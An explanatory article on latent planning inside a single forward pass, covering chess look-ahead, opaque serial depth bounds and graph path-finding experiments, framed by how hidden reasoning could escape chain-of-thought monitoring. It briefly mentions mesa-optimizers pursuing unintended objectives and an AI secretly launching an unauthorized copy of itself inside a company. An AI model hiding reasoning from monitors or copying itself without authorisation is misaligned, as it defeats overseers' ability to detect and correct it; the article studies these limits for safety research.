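# How much planning neural networks do within a single forward pass

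## What a forward pass is and what would count as planning inside it

A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers of a neural network. It yields one token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model, or one move in a network that plays chess. During the pass, the network computes many numbers, called activations. They have no obvious meaning to a person, but some of them concern words or moves several steps ahead. Researchers disagree about how far this preparation goes and when to call it planning.

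Interest in planning within a forward pass is partly practical, because developers monitor reasoning models by reading what they write. These language models are trained to produce long intermediate steps before an answer, and developers check this written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs that a model is about to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended the practice but warned that it misses some misbehavior and may be fragile. The text is also an incomplete record of what happens inside the model, as Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* It leaves out anything the model prepares in its activations but never writes down. This missing part may well grow. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI found that better base models and some architecture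 changes improve reasoning without written steps, and it expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

### From a text to one next token

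Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gave models of the Qwen-3 family test sentences, including the unfinished "Someone who handles financial records is". Software first splits this sentence into tokens, here roughly one per word. The network then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers.

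A layer typically has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value vector from the activations at each position. It then compares the query qᵢ at position i with the key kⱼ at every position j up to i, and gives position j a weight proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ), leaving aside a scaling constant. Position i receives the weighted sum of the values. The vector at "is" can therefore take in information from "financial" and "records". The second part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the incoming vector, and the next layer starts from the sum.

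A forward pass ends after the final layer, when the network turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks a token, such as "an", and appends it to the text. The next pass takes in the longer text and produces "accountant". The model writes out reasoning in the same way. It outputs an intermediate step as ordinary tokens, and these go back in at the first layer.

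Some newer designs fit more computation into a single forward pass. A looped transformer runs tokens through the same block of layers several times before producing any text. This still meets the definition of a forward pass because it ends in a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, reports that OpenAI uses this method in part of Astra.

### What later passes can reread

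In the pass that produces "accountant", attention at "an" uses the keys and values of all the earlier words. Since no word can draw on the words after it, those keys and values are the same as in earlier passes, and the software normally stores them instead of computing them again. If a representation of "accountant" formed at the word "is", every later position can use it.

Layer 20 at a new position can read what earlier positions had computed on entering layer 20, but nothing from their layer 30. Information moves up through the layers and forward through the text, never back down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that in a standard transformer, a result from the late layers reaches the early ones only if the model writes it out as a token. A stored plan can still affect the output hundreds of words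 later, but without writing out tokens, the model can't carry out a chain of computation longer than one pass through the layers. This limits how much planning it can do between one token and the next.

Planning can take place within a single forward pass. Before a model writes "an accountant", a representation of the noun can form at "is" and influence the choice between "a" and "an" in that same pass. Rhyming can also use information from earlier passes. Given the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the largest model whose internals Hanna and Ameisen examined, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, the model attended to the end of the first and retrieved information about the sound to match, which it had computed several passes earlier. An early position's influence on a late word therefore shows that information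 persisted, but not that a single pass worked out the line.

Chess networks are a cleaner test. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network is a 15-layer transformer with the board's 64 squares in place of tokens. It receives each position as a separate input, with no stored activations from the previous move, so any look-ahead must happen within one pass.

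### Look-ahead, search and latent planning

Look-ahead means representing future moves or states and using them to choose the present move. A chess player who sees that a knight sacrifice forces a pawn to capture, and that the rook then gives mate, has looked ahead along one line of play. Search requires more, because the player or network must generate several lines, evaluate them and choose among them. Jenner and colleagues found that the chess network Leela's choice of move depends, in some positions, on internal representations of its own later moves. They claimed only look-ahead because they had not tested whether the network compares different lines.

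The stronger claim has a history in AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The training algorithm fits this definition because it searches through possible settings of the network's weights. The trained network may or may not fit it. If it does, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"), and its objective can differ from the one that guided training. In their toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to head for doors or for red things, and the training mazes don't distinguish between the two. If it learned to head for red things, then in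 a maze with blue doors and red objects it will navigate competently to the objects instead of the doors.

A system can get good results without being an optimizer in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm, and its designer did the searching. A chess network could likewise play well using only good rules of thumb learned in training. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously hard to define, and the paper chose a mechanistic definition from the many in circulation. Showing that something meets this definition requires finding the search inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues also conceded that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for what ultimately worried them, a system that pushes coherently toward an unsafe objective.

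Language models need a definition of their own, because their "moves" are words. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model with an input of n tokens engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a token or concept t that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses t, that is, words that prepare for it and fit it.

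Because k must exceed 1, predicting the next token does not count as planning. In the accountant sentence, "is" is followed by "an" and then "accountant". If a representation of "accountant" at the word "is" causes the model to output both words, the model has planned, but only two tokens ahead.

A model can easily meet the forward condition alone. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may well form a representation of Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the goal of writing "Austin" plays no part in choosing the intermediate word "is", which any model can predict without knowing the capital.

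Hanna and Ameisen's other example involves no goal. Imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has just written 6, an observer with access to its activations could predict 8, 10 and 12, because the activations encode the current number and the later numbers follow from it by arithmetic. The model need not represent 12 at this point, and 12 plays no part in producing 8. Future outputs are predictable in this way whenever the current state determines them. Much ordinary text is at least partly like this, so evidence that future words can be predicted from activations doesn't settle whether the model is planning.

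*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different definition, in which forward planning only requires that earlier positions encode properties of a later goal. It calls planning "successful" only if that encoding helps to cause the goal word and the words leading up to the goal word make it more likely. The goal can also be less specific than a single word, such as any word that rhymes with "light". Below, "latent planning" has the two-condition meaning.

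### What each method can establish

Most of the evidence comes from four methods. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained one to predict the move that Leela would make two turns later. A probe can learn to compute much of the answer itself, so they trained another on a copy of the network with random weights. It did far worse, so the information came from what Leela had learned. However, probes are known to detect information that a network never uses, and a probe on the even-number model would succeed too.

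Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input to see whether the output changes. The chess experiments used pairs of boards that differed in a small detail, such as one extra piece. The researchers ran the network on the original board, replaced the activation at one square in one layer with the one from the altered board, and let the pass continue. If the network's confidence in the right move dropped, the original activation carried information the output needed. A patch between two very different boards reveals little about look-ahead in particular, because their activations differ nearly everywhere.

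Ablation removes something, usually by setting it to zero. Hanna and Ameisen first split the activations into features, patterns that each respond to roughly one concept, and looked for features that represent the upcoming noun, such as "accountant". When a model had correctly written "an", zeroing these features lowered the probability of "an". When it had failed to write "an", multiplying them by five made it do much better. Neither change had much effect on sentences that called for "a", the more common article, which models tend to write anyway. Zeroing random features sometimes did harm too, so the ablation result alone would be weak evidence, but boosting random features did not help.

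Much of the "accountant" feature's effect on the word "an" must run through other features, including ones that promote the article, because the benefit of boosting it largely disappeared when Hanna and Ameisen held the model's other features fixed. The model might still treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would leave nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen respond that similar features appear for sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because the number to come is 1. The model is unlikely to treat "is 1" as one word, so their response seems fair, although it supports planning only at the shortest possible range.

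Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the model toward a concept. Maar and colleagues took the average activation at the end of lines that rhyme on one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added the result at a single token. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B ordinarily continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight" at the end of the first line, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The rest of the network evidently responds to such a direction many tokens later. Ablation is a better test of whether the model relies on that direction without steering.

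A successful probe shows that the information is present, patching and ablation show that the network uses it, and steering shows that it can control the output. None of these methods shows that the network uses the information to choose the steps that lead to the goal, which is what backward planning means. Testing that requires examining the words leading up to the rhyme. In the steered couplet, those words did change, from "where true joy will" to "bathed in a golden". But steering could change the wording without making it suit the new rhyme any better. Maar and colleagues therefore delete the last word of a couplet's second line, hide the first line, and have the model fill the gap. For example, they test whether the model still produces "trick" when given only "And stood for years, enduring every". If it produces the intended rhyme more often than it does for lines written toward other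 rhymes, the earlier words were leading to that rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had already found in 2025 that changing the rhyme word Claude 3.5 Haiku was preparing also changed the words before it.

Showing that a network searches would take even more evidence, because it could pass all of these tests while representing only one continuation. An experimenter would have to find several continuations represented inside the network, along with the comparison that decides between them.

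## How much step-by-step computation one forward pass allows

The steps of a search depend on one another, and each uses some of the fixed number of layers in a forward pass, so one pass can perform only a limited number of steps. Theorems from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, formalize this limit. Since March 2026, researchers have also quantified it for particular models.

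### Why layers limit dependent steps

Theorists treat a transformer as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine the outputs of earlier gates. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can run at the same time, so the circuit's speed is limited by its depth, the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. A transformer with a fixed number of layers behaves like a circuit whose depth stays the same however long the input gets. TC⁰ is the class of problems such circuits can solve if the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length and some gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs.

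TC⁰ contains problems that look sequential. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that one layer is enough to add up a long list of bits modulo 2, even though the task seems to require a running total. On three harder tasks (combining a long series of shuffles, repeatedly squaring a number, and evaluating a logic circuit), transformers that had to answer immediately needed a great many layers or failed, but fairly shallow ones succeeded when they could write out intermediate steps. Their explanation is that depth limits the number of serial operations, and that writing T tokens raises the limit to T because each token is fed back in at the first layer. They also proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything a circuit of T gates can.

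Theorists only conjecture that those three tasks need depth. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a depth limit that doesn't rely on a conjecture. Their task is a chain of lookups through L tables, where each result determines where to look in the next table. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, so the positions that hold the last table have no access to the results they would need. On long inputs, a transformer with L layers fails unless its width grows as a power of the input length. A very small transformer can succeed with L + 1 layers, and a single layer is enough if the model writes out each result.

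However, the theorem has little bearing on models of realistic size. It applies when the product of the number of attention heads, the dimension of each head and the bits per number is at most n^(1/16^L), for a model with L layers and a prompt of n tokens. For two layers and a million tokens, this limit is about 1.06, which any real network exceeds.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth. They first mark the points in a model's computation that a person can read, such as input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between marked points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. They limit the circuit's size because a shallow but enormous lookup table could imitate any network.

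Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its depth from the network as built. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step, and so does applying a simple function to one number. Summing n numbers counts as log₂ n steps (rounded up), because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. Their example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies (1), sums four numbers (2) and applies the function (1), which takes 4. The output multiplies (1) and sums four numbers (2), which takes 3, for a total of 9.

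The same accounting works for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight Google models. The smallest has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers contributes 169 steps. The other four layers cover the whole text and contribute 181 steps each at the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens. Reading the input and producing the output add 48, for a total of 4,490 steps.

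| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but only logarithmically with width and text length. Doubling the text length adds 8 to the smallest model's bound.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote software that computes such bounds in seconds but overestimates them by about 28%. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. The software gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models likely have less depth than ordinary (dense) ones. This is plausible, since experts add parameters without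 adding layers, but the comparison is poor evidence for it. The mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers, while Gemma had 48, and was about half as wide. They also evaluated it on texts of 512 tokens instead of 128,000.

A later result points the other way. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, ran the same software on the Gemma 4 family and got 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, but only 13,750 for a dense one with 31 billion. They attribute the higher figure to a step that sorts tokens by expert. The model later undoes the sort, so it adds nothing to the true depth, but the software still counts it.

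### Why planning should need depth

The theoretical argument that planning needs depth is about Markov decision processes, where an agent moves among states, each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities, and some moves bring rewards. Planning means finding the actions with the highest expected total reward. The obvious method works backward from the end, because a state's value depends on the values of the states that may follow it.

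Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this problem is as hard as any in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Another class, NC, contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length. If such circuits could solve this problem, they could solve everything in P. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass. Their inference depends on the conjecture that P is not equal to NC, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

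The theorem covers only the hardest cases of a general problem as it grows without limit. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that parallel methods solve the problem quickly when the outcome of every action is certain, as in finding a route on a map. A person may take a hundred steps to solve such a problem, but a circuit that solves it need not be a hundred gates deep.

### Extra tokens and extra loops

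Written steps lift the limit, but not all extra text does. If a prompt ends with 300 dots, each dot gives the model another position at which to run all its layers, so it can work on more things at once. The longest chain of computation stays the same, though, because the dots are the same whatever the model computes and so carry no result back to the first layer.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that, with polynomially many filler tokens, transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that what padded transformers can compute depends on their depth and numerical precision, but not on their width or type of attention. Filler can still be useful, and *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that large language models carry out intermediate steps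 of a calculation at filler positions.

Looped transformers lengthen the chain of sequential computation each time they repeat their layers. *Looped Transformers* (2026) distinguishes this recurrence, which increases sequential depth, from padding, which expands the workspace. A model that runs all its layers k times per token has about k times the opaque serial depth it would have if it ran them once.

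DiffusionGemma, a Google model from 2026, shows that the amount of computation between readable steps can depend heavily on what counts as readable. It produces text in blocks of 256 tokens, starting each block from random tokens and revising the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes along the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens it predicts are likely there. The vector can carry several candidate tokens forward without showing them in the text.

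If these intermediate states count as unreadable, the longest opaque chain runs through all 48 revisions. Engels and colleagues put the bound at 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. If the states count as readable, the chain covers one revision and the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the larger figure is a worst case. Both ratios compare upper bounds and are rough.)

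To find out which reading is right, Engels and colleagues reduced each vector to the tokens the model gave a probability of at least 3%. The model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall much, and the remaining tokens were usually guesses at the final text at or near that position. This is decent evidence that the model does little hidden work between revisions. But when they kept the eight most likely tokens instead, many of those tokens had no evident meaning. They also warn that a model trained differently, for example with much more reinforcement learning, might have far more opaque states.

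### A measure for use before training

A developer who wants to know a design's depth before building it can't run such experiments. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a variant called NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. It mainly changes which points count as readable. They must output tokens whose meanings come from initial training on human-made text or other media, and later training must not turn those tokens into a code for something else. Feeding vectors or blends of tokens back into the model fails this test. DiffusionGemma's vectors therefore count as opaque whatever experiments on them show, which rules out the lower of its two figures.

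NLS depth also counts operations differently. A gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, so each gate can do more. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of no more than 1,954 on this measure, compared with 4,490 on the March measure. For a standard transformer, NLS depth is roughly L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), where L is the number of layers, d the width and S the text length. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000. If past trends continue, they expect the depth of standard designs to double only every three or four years. A model that reasoned for 1,000 steps by feeding vectors back to its first layer would multiply its depth by 1,000.

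The measure has flaws of its own, which they acknowledge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scores high partly because it repeats a normalization that handles 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. This repetition is very unlikely to be hidden reasoning, and the model's longest path would be 25% shorter without it.

NLS depth also counts written reasoning as readable even if training has garbled it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that written reasoning often doesn't lead logically to the answer and gives users little insight into how the model works. If they are right, the opaque chain in a reasoning model could span many tokens, and both measures would understate it.

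### What a limit on depth leaves open

An upper bound rules out a task only if the task requires more depth than the bound allows, and nobody has a figure for the depth that realistic planning tasks require. For example, Sheffield and colleagues argue that secretly starting an unauthorized copy of a model inside a company seems to require a lot of serial thought. This is reasonable, but it doesn't provide a number to compare with 1,954 or 11,662.

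These numbers are counts of operations such as additions and multiplications, not steps of reasoning. Many of the operations go into summing long vectors, and one layer of Gemma 3 1B accounts for about 170 of them. If looking up a fact or considering a move takes at least a layer, the model has room for about two dozen dependent steps, not thousands. Training may also never teach it to use its layers that way. The numerical bounds allow far more planning than researchers have yet observed, so we can't use them to determine how much a trained model does.

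Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a system that takes constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example is whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms in first-order logic. No procedure can answer every such question in finite time, yet a language model takes no longer on a hard question than on an easy one of the same length.

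They also tested GPT-4, which solved 206 of 600 block-stacking puzzles when given one worked example. When they disguised the names of the objects and actions, it solved only 26, although ordinary planning software handles both versions equally well. They took this as a sign that the model was retrieving plans similar to ones it had seen. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and in their 2025 paper they credit recent advances in planning to models that write long reasoning and can spend more time on harder problems.

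The argument correctly shows that a single pass, as a computation of fixed length, can't guarantee the right answer to problems of unlimited difficulty. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, grants that models may find approximate shortcuts, but denies that this is reasoning unless they can also establish that the result is correct. Look-ahead and latent planning, as defined above, require neither a guarantee nor a proof of correctness. A chess player with two seconds left can still see a mate in two, though they will sometimes be wrong. A network could likewise look a few moves ahead in a fixed number of layers, get most positions right and fail on the hard ones.

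## Networks trained to find paths through graphs

Path-finding puzzles let researchers set exactly how many dependent steps a network must complete before its first output. The puzzles use graphs, which are sets of numbered points (nodes) joined by links (edges). Some networks trained on these puzzles do no better than guessing, while others look ahead 20 steps or, in a result from October 2026, as many as 256. Much of the difference comes from the training examples.

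### The star-graph task

A star graph has a central node and several branches of equal length. The network receives the edges in random order, along with the center and a target at the end of one branch. It must name the first node on the way to the target. Take a graph with three branches of three nodes, centered on node 7:

- 7 – 12 – 4 – 9
- 7 – 3 – 15 – 8
- 7 – 10 – 1 – 6

The network receives only the list "4 9, 7 3, 1 6, 12 4, 7 10, 15 8, 7 12, 10 1, 3 15", the center 7 and the target 8. The right answer is 3.

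Nodes 12, 3 and 10 each have one link to the center and one link outward, and their numbers are random labels, so nothing near the center shows which branch is correct. A network that knows only which nodes border the center will be right a third of the time. To do better by working outward from the center, it would have to follow all three branches to their ends.

Working backward is much easier because the path never forks. Node 8 links only to 15, and the other link from 15 goes to 3. Node 3 is linked to the center, so it is the answer. The task therefore requires look-ahead but not search, because a network can solve it by following a single path without comparing alternatives.

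### Why next-token training failed

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the task as a minimal test of planning. They trained networks on up to 200,000 graphs of one fixed shape to write the whole path from the center to the target. The networks included a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer. All of them fit the training examples, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right branch about as often as random guessing would.

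The cause was a shortcut. In standard training, a network predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens. When it has to predict 15 in the example, 3 is already in its input, so it only needs to find the other edge that contains 3. Only the first node requires looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. To confirm this explanation, they gave the trained networks a random neighbor of the center as the first node. The networks nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

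Once a network has learned the shortcut, it can learn more only from predicting the first node. Suppose that tracing back takes l lookups and that the network could learn any of C operations for each one. There are then Cˡ combinations, and a single wrong operation makes the final answer no better than a guess, so training can't reward partial progress. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that learning to find the right first node is then at least as hard as learning to add bits modulo 2, which a single layer can do but transformers rarely learn.

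Bachmann and Nagarajan also found that even small networks trained from scratch learned the task when they wrote the path backward from the target, because they could find each node with one lookup from the node they had just written. Some networks also learned the task on easier graphs when they had to predict the whole path without seeing any of the correct nodes. They got the later nodes right first, as one would expect if they were working back from the target.

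Later papers have reproduced this pattern. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that next-token training fails on graphs with two branches, while training to predict several tokens ahead succeeds. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), models that write from left to right stayed at about 20% accuracy on graphs with five branches, while diffusion models, which revise the whole path together, were nearly perfect. The failure is therefore better evidence about how networks learn than about what they can compute.

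### What successful networks do

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, by Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), gives the most detailed account of a network that succeeds at finding paths. They trained a network with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, using ordinary next-token training on random trees of 16 nodes in which each node has at most two children. The network had to write the path from the root to a given end node, and it did so correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

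The first layer stores the start of each edge at the position of the edge's end. The network also copies the goal to the last position in the input. From there, each later layer finds the edge that ends at the current node and fetches the node where it starts, so the network climbs one level per layer.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by taking a layer's attention output from one tree and inserting it into the network's pass over another. The two trees shared the node that this layer was supposed to retrieve, so if the account was correct, the swap would make no difference. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. This is better evidence than ordinary activation patching provides, because it tests what the activation represents as well as whether the output depends on it.

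Longer paths require climbing more levels than the network has layers, so the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It does this at positions whose own tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, then joins the partial paths at the last position. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these extra positions, performance dropped on long paths but hardly at all on short ones. The network also uses a rule of thumb in hard cases, favoring children that are not dead ends, so it partly guesses on long paths instead of relying only on the algorithm it uses for short ones.

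Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, had much more success with graphs in which paths can split and rejoin. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a network must explore from the start to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. They trained a six-layer transformer on examples spread evenly over lookaheads from 1 to 20. It solved nearly all the test problems, including those that required 15 steps or more.

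The network had only six layers, so climbing one level per layer can't explain this. Saparov and colleagues reconstructed its computation on 2,000 inputs and found that it stored, for each node, a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets, so if node 1 leads to node 3 and node 3 leads to node 5, the network can record that node 1 leads to node 5. The distance covered can double with each layer, so six layers could in principle cover 64 steps.

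However, each position in this network could attend to every other, whereas positions in a language model can attend only to earlier ones. An eight-layer network learned the task less and less often as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't help. Networks restricted to attending backward had the same difficulty. The choice of training examples also mattered a great deal. A network trained on simple random graphs, where the lookahead is usually only one or two, did poorly at a lookahead of five.

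### The Depth Ceiling

These results don't show what a model learns if it never sees an easy case. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained each model on star graphs of a single size and asked it only for the first node. This removes the Clever Hans cheat, since there are no later nodes to predict, but leaves the all-or-nothing signal. They count a branch of three nodes as three steps, but two lookups are enough to reach the answer in the example above, so their step counts are slightly high. They left out branches of two nodes, where the answer is the target's only neighbor.

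Guessing is right 50% of the time with two branches but only 10% with ten, so the researchers converted accuracy into a skill score. For k branches, skill is (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect record. They tested each model with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A model has "latent planning capacity" at a given depth if its skill is detectably above chance for at least one of these branch counts. The statistical test is strict, with a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, but a model can pass it with little skill. For example, 26 right answers on 100 ten-branch test graphs are enough.

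They trained a transformer with 1.6 million parameters from scratch and fine-tuned several pretrained language models, which had to answer without writing out any steps. The table shows for how many of the five branch counts each model beat chance.

| Model | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6M) | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 3-8B | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
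| Qwen 2.5-32B | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen 3-32B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The low threshold makes little difference here, because each model either scored at least 0.96 or was indistinguishable from chance. During training, the small transformer first learned to name an arbitrary neighbor of the center node, then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorize its training graphs. It did not reach four steps even when given up to 32 layers. GPT-4o managed only two more steps than this model, though the larger models did much better on graphs with ten branches.

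GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached seven steps, but this result isn't directly comparable with those of fine-tuned models. Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune it, so they put three solved examples in the prompt and turned off its written reasoning. Its average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, and at seven it was still detectably above chance. That is all a model needs to be credited with a number of steps, and this low bar matters more for prompted models. Without fine-tuning or examples, Qwen 3-8B is credited with three steps, although it was right on only about 40% of graphs with four branches, where guessing gives 25%.

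I would not treat five steps as a firm limit for fine-tuned models either.

Results near the limit are inconsistent. At five steps, GPT-4o solved graphs with three, five and ten branches but not four, and Qwen 3-32B solved only those with four and five. Four branches should not be harder than ten, so luck in training probably affects the results, and repeated training runs might extend the limit by a step. The small transformer also trained on far more graphs (100,000) than the 32-billion-parameter models (2,000) or GPT-4o (100). Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the limit, but think this unlikely because the failures are so abrupt.

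### Discovering a strategy and executing it

A model might fail at six steps because it can't carry out six steps in one pass, or because training never led it to a method that works. Xu and colleagues separated these explanations by testing models on deeper graphs than the ones they were trained on. Models trained on five-step graphs stayed above chance at up to eight steps, while models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never rose above chance. The models could therefore execute a method that works on the deeper graphs, but could not discover it from those graphs alone.

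The models' mistakes also suggest that they were tracing back from the target. On graphs that were too deep, models often named a later node on the correct branch instead of the first, as if they had stopped partway. Such answers made up 95% of all errors for Qwen 2.5-7B. Models can therefore carry out this strategy only to a limited depth, a few steps beyond the depth at which they can discover it.

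Writing the steps out removes both limits, at least at the depths tested. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the nodes from the target back to the answer, which would be "8 15 3" in the example. The Qwen models learned this in about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect even at 20 steps. But this training both shows the model the method and gives it a new forward pass for each step, so we can't tell from the comparison which matters more.

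In another experiment, the researchers taught the small transformer to write the steps, then removed the written steps one at a time. On graphs with two branches, it could then solve six steps in a single pass, twice the depth it had learned to solve on its own. So teaching the method helps even when the model writes nothing. With three or more branches, though, the model still failed beyond three steps.

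This distinction explains much of the apparent conflict between the earlier studies. Bachmann and Nagarajan used graphs of one fixed size, so their networks had to discover the whole method at once. Their standard branches had four nodes beyond the center, one more than Xu and colleagues' small transformer could handle, so the two results are compatible. Saparov and colleagues mixed shallow and deep problems. A network can learn a single lookup from the shallow problems, and then it only has to repeat that lookup for each further step. The random trees that Brinkmann and colleagues used also contain both short and long paths.

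Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, had already reached a similar explanation. He made the star-graph task learnable in several ways, such as hiding some of the earlier nodes during training, mixing branch lengths, or sometimes naming a node partway along the branch as the target. If the target in the example is 15 instead of 8, the model needs only one lookup to find the answer. He argues that these changes all work by breaking the task into easier parts. With each of them, models still struggled as the graphs grew.

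Theory also suggests that these models have enough layers to look further ahead than they do. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead when choosing each step of a written search. An eight-layer transformer could therefore look 33 steps ahead, but the one in *The Depth Ceiling* learned to look only three ahead. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them.

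The largest result so far supports the same view. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to give the next step of a proof in a single pass. The proofs were written in ordinary sentences with invented words. Training began with lookaheads of up to 8, and the maximum rose by 8 whenever accuracy reached 98%. The model eventually scored 98% on problems with lookaheads from 1 to 256. When it was instead trained on the full range of difficulty from the start, with the same amount of computation, it reached only 45%.

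Mixing easy and hard examples was enough to train the model up to a lookahead of 128, although it took more computation than raising the difficulty gradually. Beyond 128, the order of the examples also mattered. When Huang and colleagues raised the maximum lookahead by 64 at a time, training stalled at 128. The model has far fewer than 256 layers, so it can't be following one link per layer, but we can't tell from accuracy alone what it does instead. The deepest problems had only two branches, and progress was slower with three or four.

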